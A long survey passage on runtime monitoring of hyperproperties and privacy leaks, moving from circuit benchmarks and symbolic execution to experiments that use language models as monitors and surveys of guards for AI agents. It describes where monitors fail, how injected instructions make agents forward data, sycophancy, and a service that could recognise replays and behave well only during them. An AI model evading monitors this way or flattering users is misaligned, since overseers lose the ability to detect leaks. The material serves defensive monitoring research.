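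Acyclic graphs save more space than trees but can make checking much harder. A log of every possible sequence of 30 yes-or-no events contains over a billion runs. A tree needs a separate branch for each run, while a graph needs fewer than a hundred nodes because the "yes" and "no" paths can meet again after every event. Checking "for all" requirements on such graphs is in NL, so it takes only polynomial time. With a quantifier alternation, the problem becomes coNP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Much of the difficulty comes from measuring running time against the size of the graph, which can be far smaller than the number of runs it stores.

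The paper's motivating example is a real leak that one of its authors noticed on the conference website EDAS. A page listed his submissions with their status and session. Under "Session", an accepted paper had the entry "not yet assigned" and a rejected one had a blank. Two other papers were still listed as pending, but one had "not yet assigned" and the other had a blank, which revealed both decisions. A reader could infer them only by comparing the entries with those of the other papers. EDAS fixed the bug after hearing about it.

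If the website is deterministic, a formula with two "for all" quantifiers covers this leak. If several processes build the page at once and its contents can vary for harmless reasons, the requirement becomes generalized noninterference, which has a quantifier alternation. Checking a tree is L-complete for both requirements, but checking an acyclic graph is NL-complete for the first and coNP-complete for the second. An auditor who expects to check requirements with an alternation therefore has a reason to store the log as a tree, even though a tree takes up more space.

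### Storing demands instead of runs

Deleting dominated runs does not help when two runs place overlapping constraints on later runs but neither set of constraints includes the other. *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup, 2019) gives the example of a rule that if a happens at some step of any run, b must not happen at that step in any run. If a happens at steps 1 and 2 in one run and at steps 1 and 3 in another, neither run dominates the other, so RVHyper has to keep both. But the only constraint they place on later runs is that b must not happen at steps 1, 2 or 3.

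The monitor rewrites the formula after each event and stores only the combined constraints that the runs so far place on later ones. For example, suppose the privacy requirement covers one true-or-false input and one true-or-false output. If both are true at the first step of a run, the monitor records that in any later run whose input is true at the first step, the output must be true at that step too. It uses a logic solver to check whether the current run can still meet all the recorded constraints. If it can't, the runs violate the requirement.

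Hahn and colleagues compared two versions of this monitor with the first version of RVHyper, on the same kinds of circuit. One version used a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, and the other used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact way to store such formulas.

| Circuit | Runs | RVHyper v1 | SAT solver | BDDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR1 | 19 | 0.012 s | 0.047 s | 0.049 s |
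| XOR2 | 1,000 | 16.9 s | 1.0 s | 1.7 s |
| Counter, second test | 1,353 | 19.0 s | 13.8 s | 0.4 s |

The new monitor was slower than RVHyper on the small test and faster on the larger ones, where RVHyper had many pairs of runs to compare. On XOR2, the speedup was about as large as the one RVHyper later got from its prefix tree.

The new monitor's bigger advantage is that it can handle larger formulas. RVHyper builds its whole automaton in advance, which in the worst case takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length. For one class of formulas, RVHyper could not build the automaton when the inputs and outputs together had more than ten true-or-false statements, while the SAT version of the new monitor ran with up to 100. On a noninterference test, RVHyper handled 64-bit inputs but not 128-bit ones.

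Hahn and colleagues present an algorithm that handles formulas with exactly two "for all" quantifiers and reports a violation without identifying the runs responsible. This is a drawback for an auditor, because the pair of runs is the evidence. They also mention an earlier rewriting method, but say they did not succeed in applying it to observational determinism.

### Runs that are out of step

HyperLTL compares the first event of one run with the first event of another, the second with the second, and so on. This suits circuits, which have a clock, but AI agents can take different numbers of steps to do the same thing. In these two runs, the pricing assistant gives the same answer, but a lookup fails once in Run 2:

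| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks for a price | A asks for a price |
| 2 | Price guide lookup | Failed lookup |
| 3 | Answer: "$280" | Price guide lookup |
| 4 | End | Answer: "$280" |

A monitor that reads the runs in lockstep finds an answer at step 3 in Run 1 but not in Run 2, and reports a violation. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) extends HyperLTL to let runs proceed at different speeds. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every formula in the extended logic, whether the system satisfies the formula, but it also identifies a useful part of the logic for which an algorithm can.

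In *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers*, Chalupa and Henzinger (2023) built what they believe to be the first runtime monitor for such requirements. A prefix transducer reads each run separately up to the next relevant event, here a question or an answer. It compares the two events, discards what it has read and continues. In the example, it matches the two questions, then the two answers, and finds no violation. The simplest form of this method requires both runs to have the same number of questions and answers in the same order.

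A transducer can also write new runs without the irrelevant events, so that an ordinary HyperLTL monitor can compare them. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) notes that the ability to write makes transducers more powerful than monitors that only watch, so they need extra guarantees that they will not interfere unnecessarily with the system.

Skipping events can also hide a leak. If the second lookup happened only when B's price was high, A could learn something about the price from the delay, so the auditor would have to treat the delay as something A can see.

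### Monitoring common knowledge

Common knowledge, as in the earlier example of a sender and a receiver, can depend on a long chain of runs. Beutner and colleagues wrote the monitor MoSo for requirements of this kind. MoSo starts with one run and adds every logged run that the sender or the receiver cannot distinguish from that run. It repeats this for each added run until it finds no more. The message's arrival is common knowledge only if the message arrives in all the collected runs.

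The time MoSo takes rises steeply with the number and length of the runs. On the sender and receiver benchmark, it took half a second for 35 runs of 20 events and 231 seconds for 155 runs of 80 events. The time grew by a factor of about 450, while the number of runs grew by a factor of about four and their length by a factor of four.

Beutner and colleagues also used the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see mud on the other children's faces but not on their own. Rounds of announcements make it common knowledge who is muddy. MoSo found violations with nine children in 0.4 seconds. When the formula required it to consider every possible set of runs instead of building one up step by step, it exceeded the one-minute limit with only four children.

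How soon the monitor found a violation depended on which runs it received. With six children and no announcements, it needed an average of about four random runs. With five rounds of announcements, it needed 127, because the children knew more, and fewer runs looked alike to them.

### From circuits to AI logs

None of the measurements above come from AI systems. RVHyper and the constraint-based monitor were tested on simulated circuits and random bit sequences, and MoSo was tested on small models, a puzzle and random graphs. The EDAS leak occurred in a real system, but a person found it by looking at a web page rather than by running a monitor.

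Speed may not be the main obstacle to using these monitors on AI logs. The first version of RVHyper checked about 30,000 pairs of runs per second on XOR2. At that rate, comparing every pair among a million runs would take more than six months, even if each run had only five events. But two runs can violate the privacy requirement together only if A's first question is the same in both, so an auditor could sort the log by that question and compare only the runs that share it.

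Text is a bigger problem because sixteen characters of plain English take up 128 bits, the input size at which RVHyper could not build its automaton in the noninterference test. Someone therefore has to reduce each message to a few statements, such as "recommends less than $300", before such a monitor can process it. If a language model does this, its mistakes can create false violations or hide real ones. The circuit benchmarks do not test this step, because a simulator outputs the exact value of every signal.

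The circuits also always gave the same outputs for the same inputs and starting state. A language model can word its answer differently each time it receives the same input, so the monitor would stop at the first harmless rewording. The single pair of runs it returned would not show whether B's data change the probabilities of the model's outputs.

Comparable runs are also much easier to get from a small circuit than from ordinary customer traffic. Random inputs to a circuit with a few bits soon repeat, so runs with the same public inputs and different secrets occur by chance. The counter tests still needed more than 1,100 runs on average, even though both of the counter's inputs influence its output.

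## Benchmarks of monitors that add the missing runs

If A never asks the pricing assistant the same question twice, a cross-run monitor has nothing to compare, however long the log grows. An auditor can get the missing run by using a monitor that works out what it would have been from the program's code or a model of it, or, with access to the system, by running it again. Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider proposed the model-based method in 2018, after finding that observation alone is almost never enough for "for all, there exists" requirements. Their monitor considers only the runs allowed by a model that covers everything the system can do, instead of every conceivable run. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring.

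### Does a toll program need the exact hour?

Stucki and colleagues built minion, a gray-box monitor for data minimization. Their main example is a short Java program that calculates the fee for a trip past three toll stations from the hour the car passes each station and the number of passengers. The rate at a station is 90 from hour 9 to hour 17 and 70 at other times, with a 20% discount for three or more passengers. For each of the two road sections, the program takes the higher of the rates at the two ends. It multiplies this rate by 4 for the first section and by 7 for the second.

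The program only needs to know whether each hour is in the daytime, but this is hard to see from a log. Here are two runs from the paper:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Passengers | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 20 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 770 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 616 |

All the hours are at night, and the fees differ only because of the discount. Under the definition given earlier, the exact hour at Station 1 is unnecessary if two different hours lead to the same fee whatever the other inputs are. These two runs cannot show this, since all their inputs differ. The monitor gets the rest of the evidence from the code:

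1. Before any runs arrive, it executes the program symbolically, with symbols in place of numbers. At each "if", it follows both branches and notes the condition for each. The result is a tree of all possible paths, with a formula for the fee on each path.
2. When a run arrives, the monitor checks that the program would really have charged the recorded fee. If not, it answers "unknown", because the log does not match the program.
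3. For each input, it takes pairs of values from the log, such as hours 20 and 2 at Station 1. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for other inputs z that make the fees differ:

`∃z. fee(20, z) ≠ fee(2, z)`

4. If the solver proves that no such z exists, the monitor reports a violation. If the solver finds one or cannot decide, this pair of values gives no grounds for a violation.

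For hours 20 and 2, no such z exists, so the monitor reports a violation as soon as it has read Run 2. It takes the two hours from the log and uses the code to cover all the trips that nobody made.

### Why "violated" is possible but "satisfied" is not

The violation is final because the code rules out any later trip on which hours 20 and 2 would lead to different fees.

The code does not make a "satisfied" verdict possible in the same way. Stucki and colleagues prove that if a program has infinitely many possible inputs, no finite log can permanently satisfy the requirement, even if the program collects nothing unnecessary. Someone can always add two runs that have new values in one field and also differ in another. The enlarged log then lacks the matching runs needed to show that the new values matter.

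The toll program takes four 32-bit integers, so its inputs are finite, but their 2¹²⁸ combinations are too many for a monitor to check in practice. An auditor could instead try to prove from the code alone that every input is necessary, but no algorithm can do this for every program in a sufficiently rich programming language. For the same reason, the monitor must be free to answer "unknown".

Stucki and colleagues call a monitor sound if its definite verdicts are always right. A monitor that always answers "unknown" is therefore sound, so the proof that minion is sound does not show that it is useful. They ran tests to assess its usefulness.

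### Tests on sets of 100 runs

They tested minion on four Java programs: the toll program, a version with two stations, and two existing benchmarks called CreditApp and LoyaltyApp. They generated sets of 100 runs, ten of each kind. Some sets had random inputs. In others, a separate program had first simplified each input individually, for example by replacing every nighttime hour with 0 and every daytime hour with 9. The table gives average times for three of the programs.

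| Program | Symbolic execution | Random inputs | Simplified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll, three stations | 30.9 s | Violated, 0.6 s | Unknown, 51.2 s |
| Toll, two stations | 9.2 s | Violated, 0.4 s | Unknown, 17.3 s |
| CreditApp | 1.8 s | Violated, 0.5 s | Unknown, 19.2 s |

The monitor found the violations quickly because it could stop at the first pair of interchangeable values. With simplified inputs there was no such pair, so it had to check every pair and could at best return "unknown". LoyaltyApp also violated the requirement on random inputs, after 0.4 seconds.

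The sets also included inputs simplified by a single program that could see all the fields, which removes more information. For example, if an auction reports only the highest bid, a central program could discard all the others, but no bidder knows in advance whether their bid matters. On LoyaltyApp, checking these sets took an average of 137 seconds and still gave "unknown".

The monitor also has a "lazy" mode, which considers only values from runs with the same result. This reduced the time for the toll program with simplified inputs from 51 to 30 seconds, but it can miss violations. For example, suppose a program receives x and y and returns x, and the log contains one run with inputs 1 and 2 and another with inputs 3 and 4. In its normal mode, the monitor establishes that changing y from 2 to 4 never changes the result, although the log contains no two runs that differ only in y. The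 lazy mode skips this check because the logged results, 1 and 3, are different.

Loops are harder because symbolic execution cannot follow a loop through an unlimited number of rounds. Stucki and colleagues give the example of a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. The monitor can follow the loop for a fixed number of rounds, but if a real run takes more, the model allows results that the program could not produce, and the monitor may miss a violation. Alternatively, a programmer can annotate the loop with a fact that stays true in every round, which here is that the remainder plus y times the number of subtractions equals x. This gives the monitor a complete description of the program, but someone has to find and write such a fact for each loop.

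### Running the program a second time

Running a program again avoids the need for a model. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed executing a program once for each security level. With two levels, public and secret, this works as follows:

- The public copy receives the real public inputs, but default values such as 0 in place of the secrets. Only this copy can send output to the public.
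- The secret copy receives all the real inputs. Its output goes only to people who may see the secrets.

The public output cannot depend on the secrets, because the copy that produced it never received them. For the pricing assistant, the operator would run a copy with a default price in place of B's and send that copy's answer to A. The scheduling assistant that writes its proposal without seeing why slots are busy works on the same principle.

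Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*, describe the method as sound, meaning that a program run this way cannot leak, and precise, meaning that a program that was already secure behaves as it did before. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, call the second property transparency.

Secure multi-execution prevents leaks without deciding whether a program has one. If a program does leak, the method changes its behavior without raising an alarm. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that it is designed this way because no technique can detect violations of noninterference exactly, whether by analyzing the code or by watching the program run.

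To reach a verdict, an auditor can compare the public outputs of the real run and the copy that received default values. If the outputs differ and the program is deterministic, the two runs are a witness pair. If they match, the program may still leak. In Le Guernic's program (a), which sets x to 1 only when h is true, the outputs match whenever the real secret equals the default. The pricing assistant would also pass if it undercut B only at prices below $200 and both the real price and the default were higher.

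Trying several secrets makes a monitor less likely to miss a violation. In their work on what they call test generators, Ngo and colleagues showed that for some requirements on deterministic programs, a finite set of alternative inputs is enough to determine whether a given run violates the requirement.

### When a constructed run counts as evidence

In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa give a single account of these methods. They define a generator as a function that takes runs from the log and returns constructed ones. The formula then specifies where each run comes from:

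`∀π. ∃π′ ∈ f(π). φ(π, π′)`

Here π is any logged run, f(π) is the set of runs the generator constructs from it, and φ is the comparison. The second copy in secure multi-execution and the code model in minion are both generators.

A verdict based on constructed runs may be wrong about the real system. The conditions for trusting it depend on the verdict itself and on which quantifier the generator replaces.

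| Quantifier replaced | To trust "violated" | To trust "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| For all runs | The generator constructs only runs the system can produce | The generator constructs every run the system can produce |
| There exists a run | The generator constructs every run the system can produce | The generator constructs only runs the system can produce |

Both quantifiers in the privacy formula are "for all", so one pair of runs that breaks the formula is enough to prove a violation. The generator therefore doesn't need to construct every possible run, but the system must be able to produce each run it does construct. An auditor can guarantee this by replaying A's question on the same system with a different price for B, but not by replaying it on a newer version of the assistant, because the old version might never have given the newer one's answer.

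Generalized noninterference requires a third run to exist. To report a violation, the auditor must know that no such run is possible, which a handful of replays cannot show. So the generator has to cover every run that could serve as the third. It may also include impossible runs, which can hide a violation but cannot cause a false alarm. The same applies to minion when a loop runs for more rounds than its model covers.

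These conditions are stricter than necessary, because only runs that could affect the comparison matter. In an example from Chalupa and colleagues, a system may start in a secret or a public state, and every run from a secret state must look the same as some run from a public state. A generator that covers all runs from public states is enough to report violations, even if it produces no runs from secret states.

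Generators also change which requirements can be monitored. If a generator supplies the "there exists" part, only the "for all" part still depends on the log. Chalupa and colleagues prove that such a requirement can be monitored to the same extent as one with only "for all" quantifiers, so a monitor can use the log to prove a violation but not compliance.

### A robot, a queue and 30 programs

Chalupa and colleagues first tested whether generators find violations sooner. They simulated a robot on a 10-by-10 grid divided into areas. The robot receives a secret target cell and a public list of areas it must pass through on the way. An observer sees which area the robot is in at each step, but not which cell. Two runs with the same public list must look the same to the observer, so that the observer learns nothing about the target from the robot's route. The robot followed a randomly generated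 deterministic strategy.

When a generator sampled more runs with the same public list, the monitor typically found a violation after observing one or two runs. Without the generator, it often needed hundreds, and in many cases it gave up after 2,048 runs without finding a violation. It never found one without the generator when the list contained more than nine areas. The run counts are averages over ten repetitions and exclude the runs that the generator sampled.

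The failures are unsurprising because longer lists rarely repeat. If each item on a list of ten could be any of five areas, there would be almost 10 million possible lists. A log of 2,048 random runs contains about 2.1 million pairs of runs, so only about one log in five would contain even one pair with the same list. A faster comparison algorithm would not help with the other logs, because they would have no matching pair to find.

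In another test on the grid, the robot started from a secret location and had some freedom in choosing its moves. Every run needed a counterpart that passed through the same areas with different moves. One generator returned all runs that passed through the same areas, and another searched for a single counterpart. The second was much faster, although both could process fewer runs as the inputs grew longer. An auditor who only needs to know whether a counterpart exists should therefore search for just one.

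Sometimes the missing run is an idealized one that the system itself isn't expected to produce. An example is checking linearizability, the requirement that when several processes use a shared queue at the same time, the results should be the same as if their operations had happened one by one in some order. Chalupa and colleagues used a generator that searched for a suitable order by trial and error. With two processes adding items and two removing them, the search took 2.0 seconds for a run of 800 events and 25.2 seconds, almost 13 times as long, for a run of 2,400.

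The last test used 30 programs in C or C++, some from an existing set of security benchmarks and some modeled on known software vulnerabilities. The monitor checked each program for generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs, there is a third with the public behavior of one and the secret inputs of the other. For each program, the monitor received 200 runs produced by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. One version looked for the third run in the log, while the other used symbolic execution to search the program for it.

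The monitor that used only the log reported a violation in 27 of the 30 programs. In at least seven of these, symbolic execution found all the third runs that the requirement called for, so the reported violation was false. An auditor could not have told from the log which reports were false. These errors occur because 200 runs can be paired in 40,000 ways, and the log contains at most 200 runs to match those pairs.

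For three programs, both versions reported that the requirement held. Chalupa and colleagues warn that a "violated" verdict from the generator does not prove that the system is at fault unless the generator's search covered every run that could have matched.

Searching the program was often faster than searching the log. For several programs, the time fell from 2–4 seconds to about 0.1 seconds, because the monitor could stop at the first pair of runs that lacked the required third run. It was slower when the monitor had to search many paths. For one program that met the requirement, the time rose from 8.5 to 24.6 seconds.

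### The price of the missing runs

A cross-run monitor needs only the log, while both ways of adding runs also require access to the system, which an outside auditor may not have. Gray-box monitoring requires code that a tool can analyze, and symbolic execution took 31 seconds even on the toll program, which has about 20 lines. To prove that no matching run exists, an auditor would need a complete model of the AI assistant. These methods are unlikely to produce one because a language model has no readable branches to follow.

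Replaying an assistant requires no such model, but the auditor must restore the state in which the original run began. If the assistant has since updated its memory or the price guide has changed, the answer may differ for reasons unrelated to B's price. The replay must also not have real effects, such as sending a customer the same email twice. The auditor therefore needs a separate copy of the system, with stand-ins for any tools that act on the outside world. Real logs may not contain enough information to set up such a copy.

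The amount of computation depends on how many secrets the auditor wants to vary. Testing one alternative price for B doubles the number of runs. Full secure multi-execution needs a copy for each security level, and there are 1,024 levels if outputs may draw on any combination of ten customers' data. An auditor can avoid most of this computation by testing only the customers and questions where a leak seems most likely.

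All the re-execution benchmarks above used conventional programs or simulated robots. Monitoring a language model can also require hundreds of replays per condition to tell a leak from chance variation.

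## Controlled experiments on privacy leaks: AI monitors given one run or two

A language model can read ordinary text as it is, unlike the conventional monitors in the benchmarks above. In 2026, Xu, Pandey and colleagues tested language models as monitors for privacy leaks, showing them one run in some tests and two in others. The proofs already show that no monitor can beat guessing when clean and leaking runs look the same. The experiments measure how much of a visible leak the models notice and how well they use a second run.

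### Leaks of known visibility

In Xu's tests, several customers share one AI service. A customer asks for one of their own details, the assistant states a value, and the monitor must approve or block the reply. In a leaking session, the value belongs to another customer. The tests cover 40 kinds of personal detail, and Xu generated the sessions so that the total variation distance between clean and leaking sessions is known exactly.

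At a distance of 0, leaked and correct values have the same distribution, so they look the same. At a distance of 1, the leaked value is the wrong kind for the field, such as a shoe size given to a customer who asked for a delivery date.

Nine language models acted as monitors and saw one session at a time. At distance 0, their balanced accuracy was about 50%, which is the best any monitor can do there. At distance 1, the best possible score is 100%, and a 20-line program reached it by checking whether the field could hold that value. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. Several of the more advanced models were among the worst, because they gave nearly the same verdict every time, however obvious the leak. Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its score, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

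Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. Xu first asked the models only whether the session was safe to release, then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with both prompts, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At distance 0, the added instruction made no real difference (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the bound requires. Xu does not explain the remaining 16-point shortfall.

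An instruction like this helps only if the monitor can identify what a leak looks like. In another test, clean and leaking sessions were just as far apart, but all the values were of the right kind, and the sessions differed in which values the assistant stated. A monitor given the values that went with leaks would have scored 100%. Without that information, the short program scored 50% and the models 49.8%.

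A newer model with room to reason might well close much of the gap at distance 1, where Xu's monitors scored low, though not at distance 0. Those monitors included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and several open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Xu also limited each verdict to 40 tokens (short pieces of text), enough to write "approve" or "block" but not to reason through the case first.

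### Imagining a second run and executing one

A monitor at distance 0 needs more information, but it may also need a procedure for using it. Xu varied the information and the procedure separately. The extra information was either a second run, with the same request from the customer but different data for the other customer, or the customer's true value from storage. The procedure was a one-line rule to block if the two values differ and approve if they are the same. A monitor given the rule but only one run had to imagine the second run.

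| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The score for the imagined run was inevitable, because a monitor that makes up a second run still has information only from the first. The models correctly predicted the value in the real second run 1.2% of the time, whereas random guessing among the four possible values would have been right 25% of the time. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had already seen, and then approved the session 97% of the time, as the rule required. When they made up a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu thinks it is reasonable for a model to discount a discrepancy it invented, but a mistake to give a verdict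 anyway.

Xu also gave the models the option to answer that they could not verify the session. That was the only correct answer in these cases, but the models chose it 12.6% of the time on average, and none chose it more than 24%. Instead, they tended either to approve sessions or to block them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models on single transcripts of many kinds of misbehavior and found the same trade-off between missed misbehavior and false alarms in most of them.

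These results suggest caution about tools such as NeuroTaint, which uses a language model to predict what an agent would have done if it had read something else. The comparison is inexact because NeuroTaint's model has access to the text whose influence is in question, whereas Xu's monitors had no access to the other customer's value.

With an executed second run and the rule, individual models scored between 70% and 100%, and each scored at least 20 points higher than when it imagined the run. When models were given the stored true value, one scored 49% without the rule, but all six scored 100% with it. They were therefore able to compare two values but did not reliably do so without the rule. An operator who has the true value and knows which field to check could use ordinary software to make the comparison.

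Sometimes the customer knows the true value. Futurism describes an incident at the accounting software company Sage, where a customer asked the company's AI assistant for a list of recent invoices and also received data from other customers' accounts. The customer reported it, and Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. Sage called the issue minor and denied that the assistant had leaked sensitive information. The customer could detect this leak from one reply because they knew which invoices were theirs. They could not have detected it that way if the assistant had instead used the other accounts to shape its advice, as in the pricing example.

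Comparing conditions also detected a different kind of leak that searching the output missed. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) examined whether text that one role in a system writes privately affects what a later role writes, both when the later role could see the private text and when a mask hid it. The researchers first planted random strings and absurd claims in the private text and looked for them in the later role's output. They found none in either condition, because the models tended not to repeat irrelevant nonsense even when they could see it. They then measured how likely the same output was after the original private text and after an altered version. This test found influence in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it.

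### Replays when the wording changes

The runs in the table above differed only in the values, but a real assistant also rephrases its answers. Xu therefore let the service reword its reply freely in each replay and gave the monitors two, four or eight runs. Xu told the monitors to compare only the stated value in one group of tests and to block on any difference in another.

| Runs | Blocking on any difference | Comparing the stated value | Theoretical score |
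|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 91.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The theoretical score is what a perfect comparison of the runs would achieve. Each run picks the other customer's value at random from four options, so the comparison misses a leak only if every run picks the same value. With two runs this happens a quarter of the time, so the comparison catches 75% of leaks and passes all clean sessions, for an average of 87.5%. Eight runs are plenty here because the service copies the other customer's value outright. The earlier calculations called for hundreds or thousands of runs because the leaks they covered only made some answers slightly more likely.

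The rule of blocking on any difference should have scored 50%, since a service that rewords everything produces a difference every time. It did better because six of the seven models disregarded changes of wording, contrary to the rule. The seventh, Qwen 2.5 72B, followed the rule and scored 55% with two runs and 54% with eight. Xu warns auditors not to rely on a model to correct a bad rule.

Comparing only the stated value works if the leak is in that value. In the next test, the replies also mentioned a second detail in passing, and the leak could be in either the value or the detail.

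| What the monitor compares | Leaks caught in the stated value | Leaks caught in the second detail | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole answer | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

If leaks were equally common in both details, the narrow comparison would have a balanced accuracy of about 75% and the broad one about 60%. But the narrow comparison misses nearly every leak in the second detail, which it wasn't designed to check. GPT-4o's results fell between the two because it didn't apply the broad rule literally. It flagged 6% of clean sessions and caught 40% of the leaks in the second detail. An auditor who knew about the second detail could add it to the narrow comparison, so the trade-off is worst for leaks that nobody has thought of.

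### Sycophancy, long sessions and a real software flaw

Xu repeated the main experiment for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. If a user says a claim is true and the model agrees, the model may be honest or it may be flattering the user, so here too an auditor needs a second run, in which the user takes the opposite view. Monitors with one run scored 49.6%, and those that imagined the second run scored 50.2%.

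A real second run helped less reliably than it had with privacy. Models given the rule as well averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini scored 50%, though it had scored in the high nineties on privacy. GPT-4o scored 99% with only the two runs and 89% when it also had the rule. Auditors therefore have to test a monitor on each requirement they plan to use it for.

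Monitors with one run stayed within a percentage point of 50% as Xu extended the privacy sessions from 2 turns to 64. With two runs and the rule, five of the seven models held steady or improved. The other two, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and Qwen 2.5, lost up to 39 points, although there was no sign of this in their results on short sessions.

Xu also used sessions from a real flaw, since fixed, in vLLM, a program for serving language models. The flaw could cause the server to send one customer's cached data to another. Monitors scored 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two and the rule, close to the results on invented sessions. The leak in this test came from real code, but the values were artificial. None of Xu's tests involved a working agent with tools and its own memory. Xu adds that a service able to recognize a replay could behave well only during the replay,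 so a clean comparison would be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

### A benchmark that two AI judges approved

The first version of Xu's benchmark had a fault that invalidated several findings. Xu had written one correct value and one leaked value by hand for each of the 40 fields. Two advanced language models reviewed the set and agreed that nobody could spot any of the 40 leaks from one session.

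Each pair had seemed plausible by itself, but a count across the whole set revealed a pattern. The two values could be ranked in 28 of the pairs, and in 25 of those the leaked value was the larger, the later or the higher in tier. An imbalance that large would occur fewer than three times in 100,000 if the order were random. A monitor could therefore beat guessing by blocking whatever looked large, without considering whose value it was.

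Xu rebuilt the sessions so that every value was as likely to be the leaked one as the correct one, and three findings fell:

- One model had stayed at 50% whatever help it received. It now reached 79%.
- Monitors had seemed to do worse when they reasoned first. The effect reversed.
- Models that had the stored true value but no rule had scored 90%. They dropped to 68.2%, because they had been relying partly on size.

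Results with the instruction to check the kind of value later refuted a fourth claim, that the shortfall at distance 1 was unrelated to capability.

A benchmark of this sort depends on the claim that a single log contains no clues to the violation. Xu concludes that the designer should prove this claim from the way the sessions are generated and run an automated search for accidental clues, since agreement among AI reviewers is not evidence that there are none. Such clues may also explain any published result in which a monitor seems to detect a two-run violation from one run.

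### Nine judges and the calendar example

Pandey and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed them 4,000 tokens per answer. They used the scheduling assistant whose choice of slot depends on the hidden reason another slot is busy. They ran ten variants, with different slots, reasons and wording, three times each. Nine models judged the assistant's actions one at a time and could block any of them.

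Eight of the nine judges never blocked anything in the 30 trials. Kimi K2.6 blocked an action in three, but it also blocked one in 30 trials where nothing leaked, so it was probably just a little more cautious. The judges were not approving everything, since all nine blocked the assistant every time an injected instruction made it forward data to an outsider.

The researchers then showed the same models both runs together. Eight of them flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. Weak models or too little room to reason can therefore hardly explain the failure on single actions. The theorem on single-run monitors implies that showing the models one whole run would not have solved the problem either.

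The near-perfect scores on pairs should be read more cautiously. The 30 trials cover only ten cases, and repeating a case only tests whether a model gives the same answer again. The published counts also include only pairs with a violation, so a judge that flagged every pair would have scored 30 out of 30. The counts therefore do not measure how often these models would accuse an honest assistant. Xu's 90.0% is lower, but it takes false alarms into account.

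Pandey and colleagues also built the assistant in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents, and gave it a guard that checked permissions, purpose, data sources and consent. The guard allowed all three actions in both runs, but a program that compared the runs flagged them. The researchers point out that the assistant might have chosen different slots for a harmless reason, such as arbitrary tie-breaking. A guard that is given one action at a time cannot distinguish that harmless difference from a leak.

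### Guards for working agents

Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing safeguards to find out whether they compare runs. They listed eight kinds of violation, including straying from the user's task, sharing without consent and using delegated authority without a fresh check. They then determined which kinds each safeguard could cover, based on its published design.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Kinds covered, out of 8 |
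|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, which a person sees | 0 |
| Task Shield | Whether each action fits the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Where data came from and what depends on them | 3 |
| CaMeL | Flow of data, flow of control, and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Labels on data | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels on data and their origin | 7 |

None of the six safeguards covers the eighth kind of violation, the calendar violation. Here "not covered" means that a safeguard cannot catch the violation without also stopping honest assistants, as Fides would. The researchers did not run any of these systems, so the table describes their designs and does not measure how well the software works. The exercise is so formal that human approval gets a zero, even though a person might easily notice an email to the wrong address.

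Some guards outside the survey compare runs, but for another purpose. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends agents against prompt injection by running the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one and the retrieved emails and web pages unchanged. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably comes from an instruction hidden in that material, so the guard reports an attack. In tests with GPT-4o, a version that also added a warning prompt cut the share of successful attacks to 0.32%, while the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step under four conditions, with the user's request intact or masked and the outside material intact or cleaned.

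Neither guard would detect the calendar leak. MELON flags two runs that are too similar, while a privacy monitor would have to vary the private data, hold the request fixed, and check whether the runs differ. But these systems show that guards can use replay while the agent is running, not only in later audits.

A guard can prevent some violations without a replay if it keeps a record of earlier actions. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to share a limited amount in total. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the user's task made no measurable difference, and the agent still exceeded the total in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total and refused any action that would exceed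 the limit reduced violations to zero.

That guard blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs, but there were only 60 of each kind, so the true false-alarm rate for either kind could still be almost 5%. A second agent, running on Gemma 4, never broke the rule, with or without a guard. The experiment provides no evidence about the calendar leak, where a running total would not help.

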